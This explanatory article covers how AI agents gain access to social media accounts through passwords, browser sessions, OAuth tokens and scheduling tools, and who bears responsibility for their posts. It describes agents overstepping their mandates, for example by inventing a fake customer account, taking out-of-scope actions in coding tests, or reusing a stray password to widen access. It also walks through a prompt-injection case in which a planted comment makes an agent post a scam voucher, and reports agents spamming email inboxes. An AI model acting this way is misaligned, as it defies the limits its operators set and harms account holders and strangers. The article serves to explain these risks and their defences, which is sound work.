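# AI agents and social media accounts: how agents get access and who is responsible for what they post

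## Agents, accounts and what counts as a sanctioned action

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input at each step. On social media, an agent can write a post, answer a comment, follow someone, send a private message or open a new account. Some agents use an account that a person or company has lent them, and others have their own. Readers often cannot tell that an agent is involved. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. So when a post causes trouble, someone has to establish who gave the agent access, what that person asked it to do, and whether the request covered the post.

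### How an agent works

Whereas a chatbot returns an answer and stops, an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it completes the task or needs a person's input. This description comes from *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The post divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained system that produces the text and plans, and the harness is the instructions and guardrails around it. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or a posting function. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, sites and systems it can reach from there. In Anthropic's example, an agent files travel expenses. Its harness might require a person to confirm each claim before the agent submits it. Without tools, the agent could read a receipt but not submit a claim.

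The model only produces output, and other software has to act on it. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, the model receives a list of available tools and calls one by writing a message addressed to it by name. The surrounding program runs the tool, adds the tool's response to the conversation and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the model's output marks the end of its turn. An agent therefore posts to social media by writing a message to a posting tool, and the surrounding program sends the post to the platform.

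That software usually handles the login as well. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat managing identity and credentials as part of the harness. They also point out that how well a model reasons doesn't determine what it has the authority to do, so even a weak model can hold broad credentials.

### What it means for software to have an account

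An account is a platform's record of a member, together with a set of rights, usually to read what the account can see (including private messages), publish under its name, message other people, and change settings such as the profile or password. Software "has" an account when it holds a credential that the platform accepts and can use at least some of those rights. The risks depend on which rights an agent has, since posting can embarrass the account's owner and changing the password can lock the owner out.

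A credential is anything that proves a right of access. It may be a password, a logged-in browser session, an API key (a string that gives a program access to a platform's programming interface) or an access token (a revocable string that lets software act on an account without the account's password). A token's scope is the list of actions it permits.

A credential often doesn't prove who is using it. *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this point about API keys and bearer tokens, which work for any person or program that presents them. The account owner, her agent and a thief with a copied key can look much the same to the platform.

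An account still belongs to its holder when an agent is given access to it. In *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis of who should control this kind of access, Zhang and Xu (2026) describe the agent as a proxy exercising privileges that the account holder already has. The holder can end the arrangement, the account keeps the holder's identity, and the agent gains no right that the holder lacked. This grant of limited authority is called delegation. Platforms long relied on the assumption that whoever held an account also operated it, as Zhang and Xu observe, but delegation breaks that assumption.

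### The parties behind a post

Suppose the owner of a bakery installs an agent program, connects it to the bakery's account on a social network and types "Grow our following." She is the operator, the person or company that starts an agent and gives it instructions and access. The bakery is the account holder, because the account is in its name. The company that trained the agent's model is the model developer, and the company that supplied the program built around the model is the software maker. The social network is the platform.

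One party can hold several of the five roles. If the bakery's owner trades under her own name, she is both operator and account holder. If she hires a marketing firm to run the agent, the firm becomes the operator and the bakery remains the account holder. OpenAI is both model developer and software maker for its ChatGPT Agent, but that arrangement is less common. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, usually another company's. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, runs on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues note that the maker of such a product cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect how the model works. A social network that put an agent built on its own model into its own app would be platform, software maker and model developer.

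The companies' own documents use some of these words differently. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's statement of the values and conduct it intends for Claude, uses "operator" only for those who access Claude through the company's programming interface, typically to build a product, and "user" for whoever talks to Claude. One party can be both. In this vocabulary, the bakery owner is a user and the maker of her agent program is the operator.

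People outside all five roles can also bear the consequences, such as a customer whom the bakery's agent insults in a reply. Zhu and Cai keep these people separate because they may not have delegated or operated anything.

### Five kinds of action

A mandate is a general task, with whatever limits the operator attaches. A bakery owner gives her agent a mandate when she tells it to "grow our following" but never mention other bakeries. A mandate differs from an instruction to perform one particular act, which she also gives on Thursday by asking the agent to announce that the shop opens at seven on Saturday. Five posts follow over the next week.

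Suppose an owner tells her agent to announce Saturday's opening time, and it posts "We open at 7 this Saturday." This is an instructed action, even though the agent chose the words. If the post had also promised free coffee to the first twenty customers, her instruction would have covered the opening time but not the coffee, so a single post can contain both instructed and uninstructed statements.

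The AI agent next posts a photograph of loaves with the caption "Rye is just out of the oven. Seeded or plain tomorrow?" Nobody asked for this post, but it falls within the agent's mandate because bakeries ordinarily post pictures of bread to gain followers. The law on human agents, who act on behalf of someone else, has long dealt with such gaps in instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a person told to send a document by overnight mail. If nobody named a courier, that person may choose one. If the limit is $100 and the document must arrive by morning, paying $95 would probably be reasonable even though a $75 service exists, but paying $150 would exceed the person's authority.

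Suppose a bakery owner asks an agent to get her more followers, and it opens a second account in the name of an invented customer and posts "Drove forty minutes for this sourdough. Follow them!" The owner never forbade this because it never occurred to her, but it is still outside the agent's mandate, since a request for more followers doesn't authorise inventing people. Researchers have several names for this pattern. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day, uses "overreach" for steps that may look useful but that the task never authorised, such as phoning an airport when nobody had requested a call. The study also counts actions that produce nothing visible, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The bakery's agent would overreach in the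 same way if it searched customers' private messages for ideas.

The fourth post reads, "Still queueing at Hartley's? Our croissants are better." Hartley's is a rival bakery, so this post is a forbidden action even if it wins followers.

The last post offers a €50 bakery voucher and links to a site the owner has never seen. A stranger had left a comment under the rye photograph telling any AI managing the page to publish the offer. Planting text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction is called prompt injection. The resulting post is a hijacked action, meaning one caused by an outsider who has taken over the agent or its credentials. A thief who copied the access token and published the same offer directly would also have hijacked the account, with no model involved. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat instructions inside such material as information, not commands,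 and OpenAI gives them no authority by default. Anthropic concedes that even its combined layers of defence are no guarantee. Outsiders can also influence an agent without hijacking it, as when a customer asks in a comment to see the seeded loaf and gets a picture of it, which is much how the owner hoped the agent would be used.

The opening hours and the rye photograph are sanctioned actions, and the fake customer and the jibe at Hartley's are unsanctioned. The voucher is a separate case because its aim came from a stranger, not from a good or bad reading of the owner's request. These labels concern only the operator's wishes. If the owner had ordered the fake customer herself, the post would have been sanctioned but might still have broken the law or the platform's rules.

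### Loose mandates and silence

The post about Hartley's is easy to classify because the owner wrote a sentence we can check it against. The only instruction that covers the rye photograph and the fake customer is "grow our following", and many possible posts fall between those two. For example, the agent might announce a free loaf for the thousandth follower. Shops run such offers, this one would give away only one loaf, and the owner might well have agreed to it. But the agent could follow the same instruction by offering a free loaf to every new follower, which could use up the shop's stock.

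Riedl and Desai consider it impractical, if not impossible, to list every acceptable behaviour or constraint for a complex system in a complex setting. Even if a user could write a complete list, there would be little point in having an agent. The ability to handle under-specified instructions is one of Staufer and colleagues' four conditions for counting a product as an agent, and OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

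Model developers have therefore written rules for interpreting instructions, but these leave much open. Askell and Carlsmith want models to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed. OpenAI is stricter and says its models should never pursue a goal in ways that are not "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions", so a model advising on a dispute with a colleague may suggest what to write but must not message the colleague itself. In the bakery example, this test excludes the fake customer and probably both free-loaf offers. It also does not clearly permit the rye photograph, since "grow our following" does not logically dictate any particular post.

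OpenAI addresses this with a scope agreed in advance, which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop for approval. The agent has to stay within that scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document. For the bakery, it might be enough to add one sentence saying that the agent may post photographs and replies but needs the owner's approval for offers, private messages and new accounts.

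There is evidence that telling an agent what the user has consented to makes it less likely to overstep. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless chores, such as tidying a folder in which two files were rubbish and another was the only copy of some production credentials. Each chore came in two versions, identical except that one included a block stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took an out-of-scope action in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% of runs without it. Across the models they compared, removing the block raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points.

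The software around the model mattered too. OpenHands, a program designed to ask before continuing, had overstepping rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, against 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products. The same model ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product it ran in. These were file and command-line tasks with traps built into them, so the percentages do not predict how often an agent will overstep on a social network. They suggest that agents handle stated limits much better than unstated ones, but operators can state only the limits they have thought of. In July 2026, for example, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given internet access for downloading tools used it against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* lists the lack of a specific instruction against doing so as one of the causes.

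An agent can also stop and ask the owner, though each question takes up some of the time she hoped to save. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations and reports that it checks in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. If nobody asks and nobody has written down the limit, the owner can decide what her mandate meant after seeing how the post went. She might call a free-loaf offer part of growing the following if it brought in a thousand customers, but the agent's own idea if those customers were angry. Her later account of the mandate is therefore weaker evidence than anything she wrote before the post appeared.

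### When the token and the operator disagree

The access token on the bakery's account lets software publish posts, whatever they say. It therefore permits the posts about the opening hours and the rye as well as the jibe at Hartley's and the voucher. The token's permissions, called scopes, each cover a type of action, such as publishing or reading messages. The platform enforces these scopes but cannot tell what the owner wanted a post to contain.

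*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes the distinction using two sets. *K* is everything an agent is technically capable of doing, given its model, tools, credentials and surroundings, and *A* is the upper limit of the authority declared by the person it acts for. Giving an agent a tool or assigning it a role in a prompt does not enlarge *A*. A research agent might be able to compose a valid request to a stockbroker without having the authority to place an order. In the bakery example, the post about Hartley's was likewise inside *K* but outside *A*.

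A token can also permit less than the owner wants. Suppose the bakery owner asks her agent to answer customers' private messages, but the token she approved covers only public posts, so the platform refuses. Usually she gets an error message and approves a wider token. It becomes more serious if the agent finds another way in. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability or use a stray credential to widen its access. If the bakery's agent found the owner's password in a text file and logged in with it, it would be sending the replies she asked for through a login she had not asked for.

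## Letting an agent use a person's or company's account

An account holder can give an agent access in four ways. They can share the password, let the agent work in a browser that is already logged in, approve an access token for it, or let it queue posts in a scheduling tool connected to the account with its own token. All four let the agent post, but they differ in what else the agent could do, what the platform can tell about who is posting, how the owner takes the access back, and what a thief could do with a stolen credential.

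### Handing over the password

The simplest method is to give the agent the username and password and have it fill in the login form. If the account also requires a one-time code, the owner has to pass that on too. Once logged in, the agent can do nearly everything the owner can, including reading private messages and, on many platforms, changing the password or recovery email address. The platform normally treats the login as the owner's because the password is correct, though an unfamiliar computer or mechanical typing may trigger a security check.

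These checks are an obstacle for OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own machines to keep a personal agent always available. According to *Browser login*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, automated logins often trigger a site's anti-bot defences and can lock the account. OpenClaw therefore recommends that the owner sign in by hand, though it lets the agent enter credentials the owner has supplied for a task she authorised, as long as they stay out of the chat. Another published copy of the page tells owners not to give the model their credentials at all.

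If someone types a password into the chat, the model reads it and the program may save it. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* warns that saved transcripts can include pasted secrets, which any user or program with access to those files can read.

The owner takes back access by changing the password and logging out all other sessions, since on some platforms a session opened with the old password stays logged in after the change. A leaked password does more damage than any other credential described here, because the thief may be able to lock the owner out and can try the same password on other sites.

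Companies often run agents on credentials meant for someone else. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest use credentials inherited from people. If two employees and an agent share one password for a company's social media account, the platform's login record may not show which of them wrote a particular post.

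### Working inside a logged-in session

An agent can use an account without having the password. When someone logs in, the website sends their browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser attaches to each later request. The site treats any request carrying that cookie as coming from the person who logged in. An agent that controls the browser can therefore do whatever the owner could, except where the site requires the password again, as many sites do before letting a user change their email address.

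Some agents work in the browser their user already has open. Anthropic's extension reads pages, types and clicks using the user's existing logins (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists LinkedIn among the sites where its agent can act this way. Google's Gemini can access every site where the user is signed in (*Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*). It can also sign in to other sites through Google's password manager without being given the passwords.

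Letting an agent use a browser that is already logged in takes no setup, but the same browser may also be logged in to the owner's email and bank. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that an agent attached to an existing Chrome session can "act as you" wherever that browser profile has access. OpenClaw's extension can restrict the agent to a chosen group of tabs, but OpenClaw recommends giving new connections to a personal browser access to all ordinary tabs.

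Other agents get their own browser, which starts without any logins. By default, OpenClaw uses a separate Chrome profile, where the owner signs in by hand. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a browser inside Anthropic's desktop app that can import cookies from the user's normal browser. Every site on the import list is selected by default, so a user who doesn't change the selection imports cookies for all of them. Banking, email and sign-in sites are labeled and appear first. If the user signs in to a site in the built-in browser, Claude can still use that login in later sessions on the same computer.

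ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and can keep working after the user turns off her own. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent pauses when it reaches a sign-in page. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the agent then shows the user a form. What she types goes directly to the remote browser, so the model doesn't see her password and ChatGPT doesn't store it. She stays logged in until the session expires or she clears it.

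When a reviewer tried this feature for MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, some websites blocked the login, and one required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, which the reviewer had to solve by hand. But after signing in to two sites on an iPhone, the reviewer could also use them from a Mac, because the sessions were in the cloud. Someone who broke into the bakery owner's ChatGPT account might therefore find an agent already logged in to her social network.

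The owner withdraws this kind of access by logging out the agent's browser, either from the platform's list of active sessions or by clearing the browser's data for that site. Stopping a task does not withdraw access. If a user stops Gemini Spark, Google's task-running agent, from browsing in the Chrome side panel, Spark may look for another way to finish the task, such as using a remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a separate stop button in Spark's text box.

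A thief who copies a session cookie can often use the account from another computer without the password or a one-time code, until the session ends. For this reason, when OpenAI retired its AI browser, Atlas, in August 2026, it told departing users to treat exported cookie and session files as sensitive data (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*).

### Why the platform cannot easily tell the agent from its user

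A platform that checks only the login, the network address and the browser's name can't distinguish a post by the bakery owner from one her agent makes in the same browser at home. Both requests carry the same cookie, which proves only that someone logged in earlier, and both come from the same internet connection and report the same version of Chrome. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent* that many agents use ordinary Chromium-based browsers, that those running on the user's machine send traffic from a home network, and that not all agents identify themselves.

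The cloud browser is easier to recognise because it adds a cryptographic signature to each request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how a website can use the signature to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT. The site can then allow or block it. Websites can identify an agent this way only if its maker chooses to sign its traffic.

Agents also move around a page differently from people. Wang and colleagues built a test website and had seven agents and 56 students use it to book a flight, shop and write a forum post. They recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser and 50 features of the visitor's behaviour. Browser features helped little when several agents used the same browser, but typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from the students and from one another. For example, some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to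 a button without moving the pointer across the page. The classifier trained on these features detected all seven agents, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a large web security company, detected one. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined browser behaviour with network connection details and distinguished six agent systems from human visitors with 100% accuracy.

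So an agent using its owner's login matches her on the signals that most sites check, but it may not type and scroll as she does. Both studies tested a small set of agents, and Wang and colleagues expect that future ones may behave more like people. Even a perfect detector would show only that software had operated the page, not whether the owner had asked for the post. Platforms still have reasons to want this information. Zhang and Xu note that automated use of accounts can weaken the signals platforms rely on to catch fraud. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the maker of the AI browser Comet, raises the question of whether a platform may block an agent that a user has let into their account.

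### How OpenClaw stores logins and sends messages

An always-on agent needs logins that work while its owner is asleep. OpenClaw's gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's computer or server, keeps these logins. OpenClaw's *WhatsApp* explains that the owner connects WhatsApp by scanning a QR code with her phone, much as she would to use WhatsApp on a laptop. The gateway becomes a linked device on her account and sends the agent's messages through that session.

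OpenClaw recommends giving the agent a separate phone number but also supports using the owner's personal one. If the agent uses the personal number, the owner's friends and customers get messages from that number whether the owner or the agent wrote them. GoClaw is a different project that links to WhatsApp in a similar way, and its *WhatsApp Channel* warns that messages appear to come from the user and that contacts can't tell they come from an AI.

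By default, the owner of an OpenClaw agent has to approve a pairing code before a stranger can talk to it on WhatsApp. The owner can instead list the phone numbers allowed to message it. This list controls who can start a private conversation with the agent, but it does not stop the agent from sending messages to a WhatsApp group or channel when a task explicitly calls for it.

For posting on X, OpenClaw recommends using the browser profile in which the owner has signed in by hand. Add-ons can automate more of the process. One of them, *x-twitter-browser* by the developer clawgrid, saves the session from one login in a visible browser window, then reuses it to post, reply, repost and like through a browser with no visible window. It doesn't use X's official programming interface, although X bans automation by any other means.

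All of these logins are stored on the owner's machine. The WhatsApp login has its own credentials file, Slack tokens are in the configuration or the system's environment settings, and OAuth tokens for connected tools are in a database. OpenClaw tells owners to assume that anything in its folder may contain secrets, to restrict the folder to their own user account and to encrypt the disk.

In a threat analysis of OpenClaw, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rated its storage of unencrypted credentials as critical. Anyone able to read the files could take over accounts on every connected service. OpenClaw's logout command stops the WhatsApp connection and deletes the login stored on that machine. If someone has already copied the login file, the owner should also use her phone to unlink the device, because logging out doesn't delete the copy.

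### Granting an access token through OAuth

OAuth is a standard procedure for granting an access token. The software maker first registers the program with the platform, which gives the program an identifier and records its name. Connecting the bakery's account then goes like this:

1. The owner clicks "connect account" in the agent program. The program sends her browser to the platform with its identifier and a list of the scopes it wants, such as reading comments and publishing posts.
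2. She logs in on the platform's own page. A consent screen shows the program's name and the permissions it has requested, and she approves or refuses them.
3. If she approves, the platform sends her browser back to the program with a short-lived code. The program exchanges this code for an access token.
4. When the agent posts, the program sends the platform the token along with the text. The platform checks that the token is valid and covers publishing, then publishes the post under the bakery's name.
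5. The token may expire, often within hours. Many programs also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for a new access token without asking her again. One click of approval can therefore keep an agent posting for months.
6. To end the arrangement, she opens the platform's list of connected apps and removes the program. The platform stops accepting its tokens, while her password and her other apps keep working.

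Changing the password is not a reliable substitute for the last step, because some platforms leave existing tokens valid.

With a token, unlike a borrowed browser session, the platform can identify which program made the request, but not whether the owner or a model wrote the text. A thief who steals the token can do what its scopes permit until it expires or the owner revokes it. If the scopes cover only publishing, the thief could post the fake voucher but couldn't read customers' messages or change the password. A stolen refresh token can prolong the access, although platforms often require the program to prove its identity before they exchange the refresh token for a new access token.

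Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles delegation from a person to one program well. It has no standard way to track a longer chain of delegation. If the bakery's agent delegates caption writing to a second agent, and that agent adds an invented discount, the platform's record shows only the program that holds the token. Some companies are developing credentials for individual agents, partly to fill this gap.

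### Letting a scheduling tool hold the token

Many businesses already plan their posts in a scheduling or marketing tool. The owner connects the tool to her social media account through the same OAuth steps, and the tool's maker stores the token on its servers. She then gives her agent a login or an API key for the tool. The agent writes a post and picks a time, and the tool publishes the post using that token.

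The agent never holds a credential for the social network, so it can do only what the tool offers, typically drafting, scheduling and publishing posts, and sometimes answering comments. It can't reach the account's password settings. But one tool often connects to several networks, so an agent set up to run the bakery's photo page may be able to post on all of them.

The platform receives a post from the scheduling tool, just as it would if an employee had written it. Otsuka and colleagues describe this longer chain, in which the agent is one step further from the platform. The tool's activity log may be the only record that distinguishes the agent's posts from the staff's, and only if the agent has its own login to the tool.

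X allows apps to publish scheduled content but prohibits posting identical content across several accounts. A tool built to publish to many accounts at once can easily break this rule. X also requires developers to keep tokens secret and to notify it immediately of a security breach involving X data.

The owner can stop the agent from adding posts by cancelling its key, but posts already in the queue may still go out. Revoking the tool's access on the platform stops the whole queue, including posts that her staff wrote. A thief who gets the agent's key could publish on every account the key reaches. If someone breaks into the tool maker's servers, many customers' tokens may leak at once, however careful each customer was.

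### How planted text turns lent access into a hijacked action

Prompt injection lets an outsider misuse a lent account without stealing its credentials. When the bakery owner asks her agent to answer comments, the comments enter the model's input alongside her request. If the model treats the stranger's comment about the voucher as an instruction, the surrounding software submits the resulting post with a valid cookie or token, so it looks ordinary to the platform. Changing the password afterwards wouldn't fix the problem, because the stranger never had it and the agent can still read the comment.

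The harm depends on what else the agent can reach. Google warns that a planted instruction could make an agent take private information from someone's emails or documents and post it on a public website. To do that, the agent needs access to both the information and the website, as it would have in a browser logged in to the owner's email and social network. A token limited to publishing posts would not by itself let the agent read her email.

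Anthropic tested this kind of attack on its browser agents in 2026. In its example, a user asks an agent logged in to her email account to draft replies, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward her other emails to the attacker. Anthropic replaced its older set of attacks with stronger ones from professional security testers after none of the older attacks succeeded against three of its newer models.

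Without additional safeguards, the new attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.6% of the cases where the model encountered them, and against the later Opus 5 in 3.8%. Anthropic then added probes that scan web content for likely attacks and warn the model, and a classifier that compares each action the agent is about to take with what the user asked for. With both defences in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic rated low-severity. The best defences available in November 2025 had lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 16.7%.

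This is strong evidence that the defences improved, although Anthropic was testing its own product and gives no separate figure for social networks. The percentages also apply to a fixed set of attacks, whereas someone targeting the bakery can keep rewording a comment until one version works, and a busy page gives the agent many comments to read. Anthropic says that attackers' methods keep changing, and its guide to permission settings advises users to watch closely when Claude sends messages in their name.

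Sometimes the person who misdirects an agent is allowed to message it. OpenClaw warns that when a whole Slack workspace can message one agent, any permitted sender can get it to use its tools, within the limits set for it. If those tools include the bakery's social account, a new Saturday assistant could have the agent post without being given the login. OpenClaw advises companies to give a shared agent its own machine, browser profile and accounts, and to keep employees' personal accounts off it.

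### The four routes compared

| Route | What the agent can do | What the platform sees | How the owner withdraws access | What a leak exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Nearly everything the owner can, often including changing the password | A normal login, perhaps from an unfamiliar device | Change the password and log out all sessions | The whole account, with a risk of lockout, and other sites where she reused the password |
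| Logged-in browser session | Whatever the owner can click, except where the site asks for the password again | The user, if the agent runs in her own browser; a named product, if its maker signs the traffic | Log the session out, or clear the agent browser's data for the site | Use of the account until the session ends, often without a password or one-time code |
| OAuth access token | Only the types of action in the token's scopes | A named program acting for the account | Remove the program from the platform's list of connected apps | The permitted actions until expiry or revocation, and possibly longer with a refresh token |
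| Scheduling tool | What the tool offers, on every account the agent can reach through it | The scheduling tool, whoever wrote the post | Cancel the agent's key and clear its queue, or revoke the tool's access on the platform | Posting on every account the agent's key reaches; many customers' tokens if the tool maker is breached |

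## Giving an agent an account of its own

An agent can also have its own account. It then has no access to its owner's private messages and can't lock her out of her own account, and a label on its profile can identify it as a bot. But someone has to open the account, and platforms design their sign-up pages to keep programs out. X and Reddit allow bots under certain conditions, while Mastodon leaves the decision to whoever runs each server.

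### Who completes each step of registration

Opening an account usually requires giving an email address or phone number, passing a test meant to stop automated sign-ups, and accepting the platform's terms. According to Mastodon's *Community Standards*, the two servers run by Mastodon's organisation, mastodon.social and mastodon.online, also ask for a date of birth because they only admit people aged 16 or over.

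Suppose the bakery owner wants a separate account that announces what has just come out of the oven. Normally she would set up the account herself and then give the agent access by one of the routes already described. X assumes this arrangement in *About automated account labels*, which describes automated accounts as ones that people on X create and manage.

An agent can complete some of the sign-up steps without human help. In *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account*, Andy, which describes itself as an AI agent built on Claude, reports registering on about a dozen Mastodon servers. On three of them, the confirmation email arrived, but the confirmation page required a CAPTCHA that Andy couldn't solve. Andy suggests using a human helper or a CAPTCHA-solving service. Confirming an email address shows only that a person or program can read the mailbox.

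Accepting the terms is different, because software isn't a legal person and can't be a party to a contract. But under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. If the bakery owner tells her agent to open an account, she has probably agreed to the terms. It is much less clear who, if anyone, has agreed when the agent opens an account for an invented customer without being asked.

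### X's rules for automated accounts

X's *Developer Guidelines* require a bot to have an "Automated" label on its profile, the operator's name in its bio, and a link to an account that a person manages. To add the label, someone selects the automation option in the bot's settings and links the managing account, which visitors can then see. X allows pseudonyms, so the link may lead to another username rather than a real name.

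X still doesn't let a labelled bot do everything a person can. The bot can publish posts on a schedule, but it can't like posts automatically, follow people in bulk or send the first private message. It can reply only to people who have engaged with it, once per interaction, and it must stop when someone asks it to. The operator needs X's written approval before using AI to write replies. The bakery's bot could announce fresh loaves, but it couldn't like every post about sourdough or reply to everyone who mentions croissants, though both are obvious ways to "grow our following". X also prohibits applications that claim to get users more followers.

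X bans automation outside its official programming interface (the API), so an agent that posts by operating the website in a logged-in browser breaks the rules even if its posts are harmless. The *Developer Guidelines* list permanent suspension as the consequence, whereas X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, list it as a possible consequence. Even if the owner approves an access token, the app's developer must still tell her what kinds of automated action the app will take and get her express consent to them.

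X has built one of these limits into its API. Cubbins reported for the technology site PiunikaWeb that since 23 February 2026, a program can post a reply through the API only if the author of the original post has mentioned the program's account or quoted its post. Enterprise customers and public utility apps are exempt, and automated posts that aren't replies are unaffected. The limit blocks this kind of spam before it appears, though only when it comes through the API.

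Automated replies continued anyway. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people, according to *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live* (Fernandez, 2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said most of them posted about AI to build a following and attract paid promotions from AI companies. Some spammers used Grok, X's own chatbot, and one operator changed methods 40 times in six months.

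Bier objected to AI engaging with users "without a human in the loop". Fernandez interprets this as allowing replies that AI drafts and a person approves. X's written rules are looser in one respect, since they allow a bot to send AI-written replies automatically once X has approved the bot. A business that wants its agent to answer comments unattended would be unwise to start without that approval.

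### Reddit's labels and human checks

Reddit may question accounts that behave like bots. Since 31 March 2026, it has also put a label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. The label is "Developer Platform App" for programs built on Reddit's own developer platform and "App" for other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or developers have registered. It applies to the whole account, so Reddit encourages people to keep automation separate from personal use. If the bakery owner let an agent post from her personal account, her own comments could appear under an "App" label.

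Registration is also becoming a condition of access. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that developers had registered about 14,000 apps by early October 2026. Unregistered bots lose access on 12 January 2027, and in March Reddit plans to close its public Data API, so developers will have to move their bots to Reddit's own platform. Rijo points out that this also affects volunteer moderators, who have spent years writing their own moderation programs.

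Reddit may require an unlabelled account to pass a human check if, for example, it posts unusually fast, and can restrict accounts that fail. Social Media Today reported that Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, mentioned "web agents" as a possible trigger but said checks would be rare. Undisclosed bots had already caused trouble on the site. In April 2025, University of Zurich researchers published the results of an experiment in which AI bots argued with Reddit users who didn't know they were talking to bots. The bots were better than people at changing users' minds.

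Reddit doesn't currently try to stop people from posting AI-written text, though individual communities can set their own standards. Its site-wide checks test whether a person runs the account.

### Mastodon's differing servers

Mastodon is software that anyone can use to run a social media server, and members of one server can follow people on another. Each server sets its own rules, and servers differ most on whether they allow bots that openly identify themselves.

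Disclosing that an account is run by AI may not be enough on mastodon.social. The *Single Instance view* on mastodon.help lists about 3.4 million users there and a rule that they must disclose their use of generative AI. The *Community Standards* also prohibit accounts that post only or mainly AI-generated content. Andy, an AI agent, had marked its account as a bot in its profile settings and had told another user that it had an operator. The moderators still suspended it, explaining that "mastodon.social does not host generative AI accounts".

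Hachyderm, another server, accepts bots under detailed conditions set out in its *Bot and Post Automation*. The server has to verify each bot, and the operator has to mark the account as automated. Most bots must also add a specific hashtag to every post so that people can filter those posts out. Accounts can normally publish up to five automated posts a day. A bot may reply when someone tags it, but it can't keep answering every later message in the conversation. Astral.Camp, by contrast, bans AI-generated text and images even when a person posts them.

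Some servers have become stricter as more agents have tried to join. In December 2025, datasci.social's *Clarifying the spam rule* (2025) allowed automated posts if members used them sparingly. By August 2026, attempts by AI bots to sign up had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks, and the server added the rule "Only human users". Szell (2026) announced the rule but expected the bots to ignore it.

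An agent banned from one server may still reach that server's members by posting from another. Mastodon.social can limit the other server or block it entirely, but that would also affect its other users.

### What happened when agents applied for themselves

Andy reported posting without trouble on a Welsh server, toot.wales. But in September 2026, jaz (2026), who helps run that server, complained of being "rules-lawyered" by an AI agent that had tried to create an account. The agent had appealed against its suspension, arguing that the server's policy prohibited practices such as mirroring content and automated hashtag posting, and that it had done none of them. It had also emailed the help line. The agent may have read the policy correctly, but a volunteer has to spend time answering an appeal that the agent can write with very little effort.

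jaz didn't name the agent or the service behind it. A week later, Managing Barista and Janitor (2026), the moderator account of another Mastodon server, wrote that reports of sign-up spam elsewhere had led to an article about iLands, a network for AI agents. That is a lead, not proof that iLands agents were trying to register. The moderator's own server had avoided the problem by approving new members by hand.

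iLands agents did send large numbers of unsolicited emails. The company PawLogic opened the network to the public in late July 2026, and PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) describes agents that keep their memories, earn money and work without constant oversight. They pay for their computing with tokens and go dormant when these run out. Smith (2026) shared a statement in which the founder, Kaixin Tang, put the population at more than 27,000 agents. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and the average agent spends about 230 a day, so the starting balance would last roughly two to six weeks.

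The agents looked for paid work by email. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen messages in three days that offered to do the writer's research for about $25 a time. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, received about 40 emails in a week. Most asked for money. Tang apologised and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind them. iLands then added an unsubscribe link.

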